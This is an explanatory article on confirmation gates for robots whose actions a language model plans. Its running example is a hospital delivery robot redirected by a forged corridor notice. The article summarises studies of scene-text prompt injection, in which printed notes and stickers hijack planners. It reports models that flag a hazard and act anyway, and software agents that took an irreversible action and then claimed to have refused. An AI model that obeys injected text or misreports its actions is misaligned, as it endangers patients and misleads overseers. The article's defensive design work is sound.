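# Human confirmation before irreversible or off-task robot actions

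## Where a confirmation step sits in a robot planned by a language model

A confirmation gate is a component in a robot's software that holds back selected actions until a person approves them. Engineers have a reason to add one when a language model plans the robot's actions, because no person writes the plan in advance or, without a gate, reviews it before the robot moves. The model receives an instruction in ordinary language, usually with camera images, and works out a sequence of actions, such as driving to the pharmacy desk, picking up a package and carrying it to a nurse station. The gate identifies actions that fall outside the task, enter a protected area or have irreversible effects, and sends them to the operator, the person entitled to give the robot its task and to approve or reject its actions.

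### From approval levels to generated code

Confirmation steps are older than language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles that set out ten levels for dividing work between a person and a computer. At the first level the person does everything, and at the tenth the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. Confirmation comes in the middle. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, while at level six it announces the action in time for the person to stop it. If the operator doesn't respond, the action is therefore blocked at level five but goes ahead at level six.

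Researchers began using language models with robots in 2022, when a group at Google had a model choose from a list of skills a robot had already learned. Other groups had models write short control programs. In *ChatGPT for Robotics* (2023), by Sai Vemprala and colleagues at Microsoft, the user inspected the generated code, tried it in simulation where possible, corrected it in conversation and only then let it run on the robot. This approval step was roughly level five, applied to a whole program at once.

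That arrangement requires a complete program to read, but many newer planners choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so no complete plan exists at the start. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, allowed between 15 and 40 commands for each simulated task. An operator who had to approve every command might save little effort by using the robot, so the gate has to select the few actions worth asking about.

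### The chain from instruction to motor

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on these robots, describes a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor data into observations. The planner, a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), turns the instruction and the observations into a plan. A policy module turns the plan into executable actions, motion control computes movements the hardware can perform, and the motors carry them out. In many designs, the plan consists of named skills with arguments, such as go_to(Station 101) or pick_up(package), which engineers have written or trained beforehand.

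The confirmation gate belongs between the choice of a named skill and motion control, because before a skill is chosen there is no definite action to judge, and after motion control the gate receives joint angles or wheel speeds, from which it is hard to work out where the robot is going. Vision-language-action models make the gate harder to place because they turn an image and an instruction into motor commands in one network. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model may never expose a plan.

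Some systems already check at this point whether the robot can carry out an action. The software in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tests whether the arm can make each proposed motion and whether the command has the right form, then runs the best candidate that passes. If none passes, the software sends the model the reasons and the model tries again. These tests don't show whether anyone wanted the motion.

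### A notice in a hospital corridor

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for checking robot actions against a signed task, gives the example of a hospital delivery robot. The operator tells the robot to carry a medicine package from the pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 has closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The planner treats the notice as a change to its task and plans a new route. The corridor is clear, the speed is normal, and nothing on the way to Station 103 endangers anyone.

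The notice may be true, it may be out of date, or somebody may have put it up to get hold of the medicine. The words are the same in each case, so reading them carefully can't show which it is, but a member of staff could probably find out with a phone call.

Safety, authorisation and reversibility are separate questions here. The action is safe as a movement through a building, but it is not authorised, because the operator said Station 101 and a sheet of paper cannot change that instruction. The new destination makes this an off-task action, meaning one outside what the operator's instruction authorises, even if it is physically safe. Whether it can be undone depends on how far the robot has got. The robot can drive back from Station 103 in a few minutes, but it cannot retrieve the medicine once a nurse there has given it to a patient. An irreversible action is one after which the robot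 cannot restore the earlier state at acceptable cost and within acceptable time.

| Proposed action | Safe? | Authorised? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to Station 101 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drive to Station 103 | Yes | No | Yes, though the deadline may pass |
| Hand over the medicine at Station 103 | Yes, as a movement | No | Not once someone has used it |
| Hand over the medicine at Station 101 | Yes | Yes | Not once someone has used it |
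| Push past a patient on the way to Station 101 | No | No | Not if the patient falls |

As the fourth row shows, a successful delivery is also hard to reverse. A simple rule that required confirmation before every irreversible action would therefore interrupt the robot at the end of each errand to confirm what the operator had already requested.

Chepuri and Srivastava treat safety and authorisation as separate questions, and their third question is whether the robot can still make progress. Experiments like those in *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) are a reason to ask about reversibility too. They fed hostile text to a simulated kitchen robot with GPT-4o-mini as its planner. In 19 of 20 runs of one task, the robot broke a mug it was supposed to put away, always before it had tried to put the mug anywhere. In one set of five runs, it then resumed the task and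 completed exactly two thirds of it each time, because the mug, one of the task's three objects, was no longer usable. These are small samples from an old, cheap model, but a better model that broke the mug could not complete the task by resuming it either.

### How often planners obey text in the scene

In security research, prompt injection means that text in a model's input data acts as a command. In scene-text injection, that text is in the robot's surroundings. Gong and colleagues write the plan as p = G(u, o), where G is the planner, u is the operator's instruction, and o is everything the robot has observed. Injection is possible because the instruction and the observations enter the same function, and if G is a language model, both may arrive as words. According to Liu and colleagues, the camera and the text recognition can work perfectly, and the error occurs afterwards, when the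 model treats the words as having authority they don't have.

In *Not What You Asked For* (2026), misleading stickers made a simulated household robot pick up the wrong object in 40 of 59 episodes. The robot mistook one object for another and did not follow a new order. A confirmation step that received only the name of the intended object would probably allow this action, because the name would match the task.

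Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) measured obedience most directly in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, with a printed note in view, and asked three models for a plan. Each model went through 1,800 trials with 20 different notes. The plan followed the note in 27.0% of trials for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never produced the wrong placements that the hostile notes aimed at. In 99.9% of the 1,105 trials where the plan followed the note, the model's stated reasoning mentioned it, so the models had not overlooked the conflict. More detailed orders from the operator did not help, and GPT-4o and Gemini obeyed the note most often when the orders spelled out the whole sorting rule.

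The percentages deserve some caution because the average depends heavily on which notes the researchers happened to write. Some notes never worked on any model, and others worked every time under certain orders. Also, no robot arm moved during the test, and newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

Chepuri and Srivastava found an even wider spread between planners when they supplied the misleading observations as text. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the injected change in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, in 86 of 120. Newer models may well do better, but *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models as software agents, without robots, found that greater capability alone did not make models resistant to injected text. The models also rarely refused outright.

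### Why the planner cannot be its own gate

Letting the planner decide when to ask for confirmation is unreliable. It has the instruction, the image and a great deal of general knowledge, but it can identify a hazard in its output and still act. Alt tested six models on eleven tasks, each of which paired an innocent instruction with a hazard in the scene. The models chose the unsafe action in 14% of episodes when he asked them in chat what an imagined robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. Across all settings, their output had flagged the hazard before the action in 73% of the unsafe episodes.

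The increase came entirely from the three models with public weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while the three closed models showed no measurable rise and the two GPT models among them stayed at or below 10%. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested models of the same GPT-6 family as coding agents, which write and run their own robot programs. In 36 tasks, they recorded no case where a model declined or asked for confirmation before acting, and between 72% and 94% of runs ended in an unsafe state. GPT-6 Astra appears in both studies, with an unsafe rate of at most 10% in one and at least 72% in the other. These figures do not contradict each other, because the tasks and surrounding software differ and some of Sun and Zhang's tasks involved hostile emails or software updates. But they suggest that a planner's caution in one installation is weak evidence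 of its caution in another, so buying a better planner may not be enough to keep a hospital's robot safe.

Having the same model review its plan in a separate call makes it much less likely to obey the notes, but the reviewer still misses some of what the planner missed. In tests by Samarakoon and colleagues, this review cut the rate of obedience to 4.1% for GPT-4o, 2.9% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. Masking all text in the image brought the rate to zero for every model, but a delivery robot may need to read the number on a door. The confirmation step also can't rely on the planner's own account of what it did. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes software agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

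The gate should judge the proposed action against records that the planner cannot rewrite, such as the operator's original instruction, the map and the measured state of the world. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) more generally advises designers to treat a language model's output as an untrusted suggestion. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes an execution rule that lets an irreversible action start only when physical measurements have established the conditions for it. The proof that the rule works assumes that the measurements are true but nothing about the planner. A mistaken reversible action wastes a limited amount of time.

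A gate that applies fixed rules independently of the planner can miss hazards the planner would recognize. As Alt observes, no specification can list every context in which an ordinary act becomes dangerous. Pouring a clear liquid into a waste beaker is routine unless the liquid is bleach and the beaker holds acid. A sensible compromise is to let a hazard warning in the planner's output add a question for the operator, but never let the planner's silence or reassurance remove one. The operator may still give the wrong answer. In some of Alt's unsafe episodes, the model first declined and a scripted operator then persuaded it to act. A gate that consulted that operator would have let the action through.

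### Acting, asking and refusing

The gate allows each proposed action, asks the operator to confirm it, or refuses it. It can let the hospital robot keep driving towards Station 101 without asking, but it sends the change to Station 103 to the operator. If the planner proposes entering a private office and filming there, which the task never permitted and no delivery needs, the gate can refuse without asking the operator. The trigger is the test for whether an action needs confirmation.

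Trigger recall is the share of actions needing confirmation that the trigger flags. Confirmation rate is the share of all actions, or of all instructions, that the gate sends to a person for confirmation. Catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer rejects. An action can need confirmation without being harmful. For example, if Station 101 really has closed, the trigger should still flag the new destination, and the operator should approve it.

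Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 need confirmation. The trigger flags 18 of those 20 and 82 others, so its recall is 90% and the operator receives 100 requests, a confirmation rate of 10%. If 10 of the requests are for harmful actions and the operator rejects 7 of them, the catch rate is 70%. Assuming that the trigger flags harmful actions as reliably as the others that need confirmation, the trigger and the operator together stop 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, of the harmful actions. Flagging more actions may raise recall, but it can also lower the catch rate through approval fatigue, the decline in the operator's attention as requests accumulate.

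The confirmation rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per errand. If the robot asks for confirmation on 10% of actions, and the requests are independent, a 20-action errand has an 88% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.9²⁰).

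## Detecting that an action departs from the stated task

The gate needs a record of the operator's request that software can compare with a proposed action in order to flag the trip to Station 103 as off-task. AuthGuard-R, the design by Chepuri and Srivastava that supplied the hospital example, creates this record before the robot moves. Other designs keep the instruction as ordinary text and use a language model to check whether each action serves it. Both kinds of check can miss an off-task action or stop a robot that is doing its job.

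### Turning the instruction into a signed mission

In AuthGuard-R, a program called the mission compiler turns the operator's sentence into a form with fixed fields. For the medicine delivery, the fields would name the robot, the package, the pharmacy desk, Station 101, the public corridor, the actions and sensors the robot may use, and the 14:30 deadline. Other fields hold numerical limits, such as a top speed, and conditions on the robot's state, such as a rule that it may return to base only when its battery is low. A language model may suggest the contents, but ordinary code checks the form and the operator must confirm it.

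The compiler has to resolve any ambiguity at this stage. An operator who types "bring the package to the office" must specify which package and which office. The command "inspect the room" leaves open whether the robot may record images, store them or send them over a network.

Once the operator has confirmed the form, the system signs it with the operator's private cryptographic key. Changing any field afterwards would invalidate the signature. The form also contains an expiry time and a single-use number, and the gate keeps a register of finished missions, so nobody can run an old mission again. The system stores the original sentence as an explanation for people, but the gate uses only the form. The signature is evidence of who approved the mission, but it does not prevent mistakes such as confirming the wrong station.

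### Checking an action field by field

One planner may express an action as a structured command, another as Python code and a third as a sentence. AuthGuard-R rewrites each proposal as a record with the type of action, the object, the starting point, the destination, numerical values such as speed and force, the tool, and the source of the values. If a protected field is missing or ambiguous, the gate rejects the action or requests clarification. The software that writes the record must not replace an unknown object with the nearest one it recognises.

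The gate first checks the mission itself: whether the signature is valid, the mission is still active and this is the right robot. It then compares the action with the mission. If C₁ to Cₘ are the individual checks on action a, under mission M, in state s and at time t, the rule is

Auth(M, a, s, t) = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₘ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the gate rejects an action that fails any check. The proposal to drive to Station 103 has the right robot, the right package and a permitted type of action, but it fails the destination check. With the rejection, the gate returns a reason code that a designer could use to explain the problem to the operator. A separate safety gate checks for collisions and other physical hazards, and the motors receive only actions that both gates accept.

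### Why a camera reading cannot replace the destination

AuthGuard-R gives each value a provenance label that records the channel it came from, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera, the microphone or the model itself. A policy lists which channels may set each field of the mission. Only an authenticated operator or supervisor may set the destination. A trusted position sensor may update the robot's location, and the camera may report that a door is closed, but text the camera reads cannot change any field of the mission.

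The planner still reads the notice and may still propose Station 103, but the gate takes the correct destination, Station 101, from the latest signed mission. However convincing the notice is, it can influence only the planner, not the stored destination. Chepuri and Srivastava prove this property, assuming that the software enforces the labels correctly and that only a newly signed mission can change a protected field.

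Each value has its own label because a single prompt can mix the operator's order, words from a poster and the model's own explanation. The label records where the value came from, not whether it is true, so text read correctly from an accurate notice still keeps the camera's label.

This protection also depends on identifying objects and places correctly. If the mission specifies package P1 and somebody has swapped the labels on two packages, the wrong package can appear in the action record as P1 and pass every check. The misleading stickers in *Not What You Asked For* caused a similar mistake. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that if the robot's positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, a correct comparison can approve an action in the wrong room.

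### Measuring how far a plan departs from the mission

Chepuri and Srivastava also define a score for the size of a departure. Each protected field j has a weight wⱼ, and dⱼ is 1 if the action violates that field and 0 if it does not. The score is the weight of the violated fields divided by the total weight:

D = (w₁d₁ + … + wₘdₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

They give no values for the weights. Suppose a hospital chooses 3 for the destination, 3 for the object, 2 for the region, 1 for the sensors and 1 for the time, a total of 10. If Station 103 lies outside the permitted area, the plan to deliver there violates the region as well as the destination, and its score is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5.

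A plan receives the score of its worst action because an average can hide a single serious departure. If nine actions comply and score 0 but a tenth scores 0.5, the average is only 0.05, even though the tenth action alone could deliver the medicine to the wrong place.

The score only measures how far an action departs from the task. The gate accepts an action only if it passes every check, which means a score of zero. With these weights, switching on a video camera during the delivery scores 0.1, so the gate rejects it, as it does the trip to Station 103. A designer might use the score to sort questions for the operator, but a low score does not guarantee a small harm, since filming a patient without permission may be more harmful than delivering a nurse's package to the next desk.

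### What the tests measured

Chepuri and Srivastava wrote eleven physically safe but unauthorised actions and seven legitimate ones. A safety gate alone accepted all eleven unauthorised actions. With an authorisation gate added, the system rejected all eleven and still accepted the seven legitimate actions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B then received misleading observations in 240 trials. The two planners proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and AuthGuard-R rejected all of them. Claude followed 23 of the misleading changes, 17 of which involved picking up a different object, while Qwen exceeded a numerical limit in all 20 trials that tested for this. Neither planner switched on a forbidden sensor or tool in any of the 40 trials of that kind.

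The perfect rejection rate is not very surprising, because once the action record contains Station 103 and the mission contains Station 101, the gate only has to compare the two values. The result mainly shows that the code applied the rule correctly in these cases. There is much less evidence about false alarms. If the seven legitimate actions were a random sample of ordinary work, accepting all seven would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 35%, at 95% confidence.

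Chepuri and Srivastava call the evaluation preliminary. They did not use a robot or a simulator loop, so the tests did not cover long tasks in which the robot moves, observes the result and plans again.

The gate also accepted an unwanted action in an early run because the mission omitted the condition that the robot return to base only when its battery was low. When the researchers added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. Even with a strict gate, someone must therefore think of the right restrictions beforehand.

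### Turning a rejection into a question

The system can turn a rejection into a confirmation step by asking the operator whether to change the mission. If the operator agrees to Station 103, the system writes a new version of the mission, which replaces the old one once the operator signs it. If the operator declines, the original mission stays in effect and the robot may continue towards Station 101.

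If the mission is changed, rather than one rejected movement approved, the rest of the trip to Station 103 will also match the new mission, so the robot does not need to ask again at every turn. AuthGuard-R can require extra approvals for riskier actions, each tied to the exact action.

The same procedure separates legitimate task changes from illegitimate ones. Chepuri and Srivastava propose testing the two in pairs. In one case, the robot receives an unsigned notice redirecting it to Station 103, which the gate should reject. In the other, it receives a signed update with the same change, which the gate should accept. A gate that rejected every change would stop all the attacks, but it would also prevent staff from redirecting the robot when a hospital station closes.

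An operator who believes a false notice may still sign the change an attacker wanted, and the gate will then enforce it.

### Asking another model to judge the action

The second method leaves the task in ordinary language, so no one has to list permitted objects or places in advance. In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), a set of security tools for software agents, a model receives the user's goal, the agent's previous steps and the action the agent has just selected, and judges whether that action is consistent with the goal.

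The judge needs a definition of an action that belongs to the task. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) requires that the action serve the user's instruction rather than an order found elsewhere, have no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and contribute to the task directly or indirectly. An inefficient or unsuccessful attempt can still qualify, so a delivery robot that takes a longer permitted route is doing its task.

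Judging each action separately can catch off-task actions that judging the task as a whole would miss. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that records the sound in a kitchen while it looks for recipes. The recordings might reveal useful ingredients, but a user who asks for recipes has not authorised them. Similarly, a robot could deliver the medicine to Station 101 on time but film private offices on the way.

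The most detailed error rates come from software agents that operate a computer through its screen. Ning and colleagues collected 2,264 steps by such agents, and human reviewers labelled 1,264 as aligned with the task and 1,000 as misaligned. The reviewers agreed closely, so their labels are a reasonable standard for comparison. Some misaligned steps were responses to hostile text, and others were harmful mistakes or irrelevant to the task.

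Ning and colleagues compared their checker, DeAction, with two earlier methods they had adapted for computer screens. Task Shield breaks the task and the action into small instructions and compares them. InferAct works out what task the agent seems to be doing and compares that with the original request. The rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that the researchers report.

| Method | Judging model | Misaligned steps missed | Aligned steps wrongly flagged |
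|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 23% | 7% |
| DeAction | GPT-5.1 Instant | 14% | 25% |
| Task Shield | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 26% | 37% |
| InferAct | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 30% | 44% |
| InferAct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 81% |

InferAct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed very little because it flagged almost everything. Even the 7% false-alarm rate in the top row could be a problem for a robot that rarely leaves its task. If 20 of 1,000 actions were off-task, a judge with the top row's error rates would flag about 15 of them and about 67 legitimate actions. Newer judging models may do better.

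DeAction first runs a quick check that lets clearly relevant actions through. It analyzes the rest in more depth, looking for hostile instructions on the screen, predicting what the action would do and comparing that result with the task. In live tests, it flagged 16% of steps and sent the agent an explanation, and the agent corrected 78% of the flagged steps without human help. A robot's confirmation gate could also let the planner correct a flagged action before asking the operator, provided that the planner cannot avoid confirmation of the original action by persuading the system that flagged it.

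In the live tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, DeAction reduced the success rate of attacks from 60% to 6%, while success on ordinary tasks fell only from 42.9% to 40.7%. The checks averaged 7.2 seconds per step. That delay might be acceptable before a robot sets off for another room, but it would be far too slow for correcting an arm's movement.

*AgentTracer* (2026) reports a lower false-alarm rate, also for software agents. Its judge wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.52%). The runs contained no attacks, so this figure does not measure how many hostile changes the method would miss.

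The closest results for robots come from *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether language models could find irrelevant, contradictory or missing steps in 1,408 actions from recordings of people doing simulated household tasks. On a single reading, GPT o4-mini found 80% of the errors, and 93% of its flags were correct. All of DeepSeek-R1's flags were correct, but it found only 68% of the errors. These figures are only a rough guide to how well a confirmation gate would work. The models were given no camera images or hostile text, and picking up an unnecessary remote control is a less serious error than delivering medicine to the wrong station.

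### Necessary steps that the operator did not mention

The operator may forget to mention that the robot has to call a lift to reach Station 101. If the mission doesn't permit this action, AuthGuard-R will reject it, even though the operator would have agreed to it. Language models that fill in the mission may forget such steps too. *VerifyLLM* (2025) found that five small models left out an average of 10 to 11 necessary actions per robot plan, including preparations and safety checks. Larger models may remember more, but the completeness of a list of permitted actions still depends on how it was produced.

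A model judge has an advantage because it can recognise that calling a lift contributes indirectly to a delivery, but it can also misunderstand ordinary preparation. When the task was to set a dinner table, a judge tested by Hariharan and colleagues flagged the agent for picking up a second plate and putting it on the table, apparently mistaking this for a repetition. Ning and colleagues also found cases where their judge assessed relevance too narrowly.

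*PlanGuard* (2026), a defence for software agents, combines the methods. An isolated model reads only the user's instruction and the list of available tools, then produces a set of expected actions. Matching actions can proceed. If the details differ, a second model decides whether the difference matters. For example, one model may write "last_week" and another "lastweek", which a strict comparison would treat as different dates.

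The second model in *PlanGuard* also receives the agent's reasoning, which the agent may have written after reading hostile text. So a cautious robot gate could use such a judge only to approve unlisted supporting actions, such as calling a lift, and send every change of destination or package to the operator. If the same supporting action kept causing questions, the hospital could add it to the standard delivery mission.

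### Instructions that leave something out

AuthGuard-R asks the operator about vague instructions before the robot starts. This works when the operator knows the missing detail, but sometimes that detail is only available after the robot starts. For example, an operator might ask the robot to deliver a package to whichever station is on duty, with the current station shown on a roster in the corridor. The robot could not complete this task if it ignored all text in its surroundings.

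Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, studied this problem in agents that work through a computer's command line. They took 89 tasks, moved a necessary detail from each instruction to somewhere the agent was likely to look, and placed an irrelevant order beside it. In one task, the agent had to repair a damaged database. The useful note described the damage, and the irrelevant order was to save the version of the computer's operating-system kernel.

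The researchers measured how often an agent completed the task after seeing the necessary detail (U) and how often it resisted the irrelevant order (R), then multiplied the two to get a task-alignment score, T = U × R. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on U and 27% on R, for a T of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77% on U and 94% on R, for a T of 72%. GPT-5.5 was slightly better at completing tasks, but it followed the irrelevant order much more often.

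Filtering out suspicious text often removed the useful detail too. One defence reduced how often GPT-5.4 mini obeyed irrelevant orders from 65% to 3%, but its task completion fell from 36% to 1%. Task Shield worked much better with this model, reducing obedience to 7% while keeping completion at 33%, but it did not work as well with the other two models tested. A defence that relies on a model to decide what is relevant can fail when that model judges relevance badly.

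Orders that fit the task were harder to reject. The open-weight model MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of orders unrelated to its task, but only 50% of those written to fit it. The notice about Station 101 is the harder kind because it concerns the delivery the robot is already making.

AuthGuard-R partly solves the duty roster problem. The operator can sign a mission that permits either Station 101 or Station 103 and let the robot use the roster to choose between them. Someone who alters the roster can then send the package to the wrong one of these two stations, but not to a third.

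### Signs that the robot should take seriously

Some misleading text contains no instruction. For example, a notice might read only "Station 101 is closed", from which the planner infers that Station 103 might be a sensible alternative. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) points out that alignment checks can miss this kind of attack in software agents, because there may be no suspicious instruction to find and the resulting action may appear to serve the user's goal. A field check would still reject Station 103, since it doesn't depend on the reason for the change.

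A field check can also give too little weight to the surroundings. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to signs that should and should not affect their behaviour. They call the difficulty "trust boundary confusion", which arises because a genuine warning and a hostile order reach the model through the same camera. They tested seven models on image editing and robot manipulation, with both helpful and misleading text in the images.

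Models that resisted misleading text did not always respond to useful warnings. Without any defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7% of the helpful text, while GPT-4o followed 8% and 65% respectively. In an image-editing test with GPT-4o, a filter that removed all embedded instructions reduced both rates to zero.

Chang and colleagues' own defence uses three model calls. The first lists every sign or instruction in the image, the second uses rules for the setting to judge whether each one is a legitimate constraint, and the third produces the plan. With this defence, none of the seven models followed more than 3.3% of the misleading text. Six followed between 90% and 100% of the helpful text, but DeepSeek-VL followed only 38%. The scores measure whether a plan became more similar to the one the sign suggested, so they measure safe behaviour only indirectly.

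The researchers also tried two cases on a real robot arm with GPT-4o as its planner. In one, a user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, not knowing that a handwritten note warned of wet paint. The arm carried out the order when the defence was off, but with the defence on, the system recognised the warning and alerted the user.

In the second case, a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". The undefended planner treated the words as a safety warning and refused a legitimate request, while the defended system ignored the artwork and completed the task. These demonstrations are useful, but two cases on one robot arm are too few to show how often the defence would work elsewhere.

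AuthGuard-R would have trouble with both cases. The operator authorised putting the rabbit in the box, so the field check would allow it, and only a separate safety gate with information about the wet paint could intervene. In the artwork case, the planner proposes no movement. The authorisation gate only examines proposed actions, so it has nothing to approve and cannot make the planner continue.

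A judge that reads signs can handle these cases better, but it may let a false sign override the user's instruction. When Chang and colleagues' system decides that a sign is helpful, it ignores the instruction and plans from the sign alone. If it mistook the forged closure notice for a genuine one, it could send the medicine to Station 103.

A robot can sometimes detect a false sign by checking it against the rest of the scene. In a test of drone landings, the words "Safe to land" appeared on a roof where people were standing. The defended system compared the words with the visible people and chose another roof. The robot in the hospital corridor has no such evidence about Station 101, which may be around several corners.

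A confirmation gate would be safer if a sign could make the robot stop or ask a question but could not authorise a new task. The wet-paint warning would then prompt a question before the arm touched the rabbit, and the closure notice would prompt one about the destination. An attacker could still delay the robot with false warnings, and the operator would have to spend time answering the robot's questions.

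## Detecting irreversible actions and crossings into protected zones

AuthGuard-R's field checks let the robot hand over the medicine at Station 101 because the operator requested it, whether or not anyone could get the medicine back afterwards. To request human confirmation before an irreversible action, the gate needs another trigger that predicts what the robot could still undo after acting. It also needs a trigger for protected zones, which are mapped areas that a robot may enter only under stated conditions. This trigger depends on the robot's location and where its route leads.

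### Being able to go back

Much of the work on irreversibility comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Many learning algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argued in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems do not satisfy this assumption, because they would break before the learner had explored much. A crashed robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own.

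They proposed a weaker requirement. Suppose somebody may recall the robot at any moment T, when it is in some state S_T. The robot's behaviour is safe at level δ if there is a return plan π that satisfies

Pr(the robot gets from S_T back to its home state by following π) ≥ δ

The probability covers bad luck and the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings. The user chooses δ. Setting it to 1 would rule out most useful activity because there is nearly always a small chance of an accident.

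This condition allows the robot to take as long as it likes to get home. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version in which it must be able to return within a fixed horizon H. A gate also needs a limit on cost, because a hospital could "undo" almost any breakage by buying a replacement. With both limits, the reversibility of an action a in state s is

R(s, a) = the highest probability, over all recovery plans, of restoring s within time H and at a cost of at most c

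and the trigger flags the action if R(s, a) < δ. Suppose a hospital sets H at ten minutes and δ at 95%. A robot that leaves a package on an open shelf can fetch it again in two minutes on 97% of attempts, so the action counts as reversible. If the shelf is in an office that somebody is about to lock for the night, the same action fails the test.

Someone also has to decide what counts as restoring s. Moldovan and Abbeel's robots only have to get back to a place. A delivery robot that gives medicine to the wrong nurse and drives back to the pharmacy meets that requirement, even though the nurse still has the medicine. The state description must therefore include the medicine, though it can leave out the robot's battery charge, which is never quite the same twice.

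Whether an action is irreversible also depends on who would reverse it. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) call a state irreversible if the robot cannot get back from it to the part of the environment where it started. Their standard example is an object that an arm has pushed off a table. If the arm can't reach the floor, dropping a plastic cup is as irreversible by this definition as breaking a glass, even though a person can pick up the cup in a few seconds. A gate that counts only what the robot can restore should therefore also record how much work the mistake would leave for a person. Otherwise it may ask for confirmation of many trivial actions.

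### How the setting changes the answer

The name of an action is often a poor guide to whether anyone can undo it.

| Action | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cup | Onto another shelf within reach | Over the edge of a table |
| Pouring | Water into a clean, empty glass | Water into a laptop |
| Cutting | Hardly ever | Food, cloth or a cable |
| Heating | Water, which cools again | An egg |
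| Discarding | Into a kitchen bin that nobody has emptied | Down a sink |
| Handing over medicine | To a nurse who is still holding it | To a patient who has swallowed it |

The trigger for confirming a cut needs to account for what the object is worth to the people concerned, which can't be determined from its shape and weight. A robot can't rejoin a cut carrot, but the loss is minor if another carrot would do just as well. If the robot cuts the cable of a patient's hearing aid, the patient may have to wait days for a new one.

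Whether discarding an object is reversible depends on timing. A letter in a kitchen bin can be recovered until somebody takes the rubbish out, so the same movement may be reversible on Monday evening and irreversible on Tuesday morning. Whether handing medicine to a nurse is reversible depends on what the nurse does next. The robot may be able to ask for the package back during the first minute, but it cannot control whether the nurse opens it.

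The system also has to determine when an action becomes irreversible. A planner may propose pouring as a single skill, but the robot can still undo picking up the jug and carrying it to the glass. Pouring becomes irreversible when the robot tilts the jug. If the gate can only check whole skills, it has to request confirmation before the robot touches the jug. Engineers could split the skill in two and add a check immediately before the tilt. The robot would then have a better view of the glass, but it would have to hold a full jug while it waited for an answer.

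### Labels attached to each skill

The simplest way to trigger confirmation is for an engineer to list the robot skills that require it. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) give every skill a written record that includes its risk level, the permissions it needs, the settings in which the robot may use it and a way to reverse it. In their example, the skill for grasping an object has medium risk, and the robot reverses it by releasing the object and retracting the arm.

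Software can read such a record quickly, and the planner can't override it. But the record is tied to the skill, and whether an action can be undone also depends on the situation. Releasing the object and retracting the arm reverses a grasp if the object is standing on a table, but not if the gripper has crushed it or the arm is now holding it over a stairwell.

A robot can also have a reversal procedure on file and still fail to reverse the action. In simulated tests by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded only 53.3% of the time. Some skills had no rollback, and the simulation assigned the rest a success rate of 88% to 92% per attempt. Because these rates were programmed in, the results don't show how often a real arm would succeed, but they illustrate why a gate shouldn't treat a filled-in rollback field as proof that an action is safe to try.

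Moldovan and Abbeel found a more basic difficulty with lists. They constructed an example in which a safe plan and an unsafe plan use the same action in the same state and differ only in what the robot does afterwards and how often, so no label on the action can be right for both plans. The same problem arises when permitted steps add up to harm that none of them would cause alone.

A list is still useful as a minimum. A hospital could require confirmation for every action that cuts, heats, discards or administers something, and for any new skill that nobody has labelled. This would have high recall on those actions, but the robot would also ask about many harmless ones, because a list of action types doesn't distinguish pouring water into a glass from pouring it into a laptop.

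### Searching for a way back

If the robot has a model of its surroundings, software can look for a return route before the robot acts. Moldovan and Abbeel's method first computes, for every state, how likely the robot is to get home from there. It then searches for the most informative trip on which this probability stays high enough. No known method can check their original condboth exactly and efficiently in general, because the problem is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check. The stricter condition can reject a safe trip, but it never approves one that fails the original condition, assuming that the robot's model is right.

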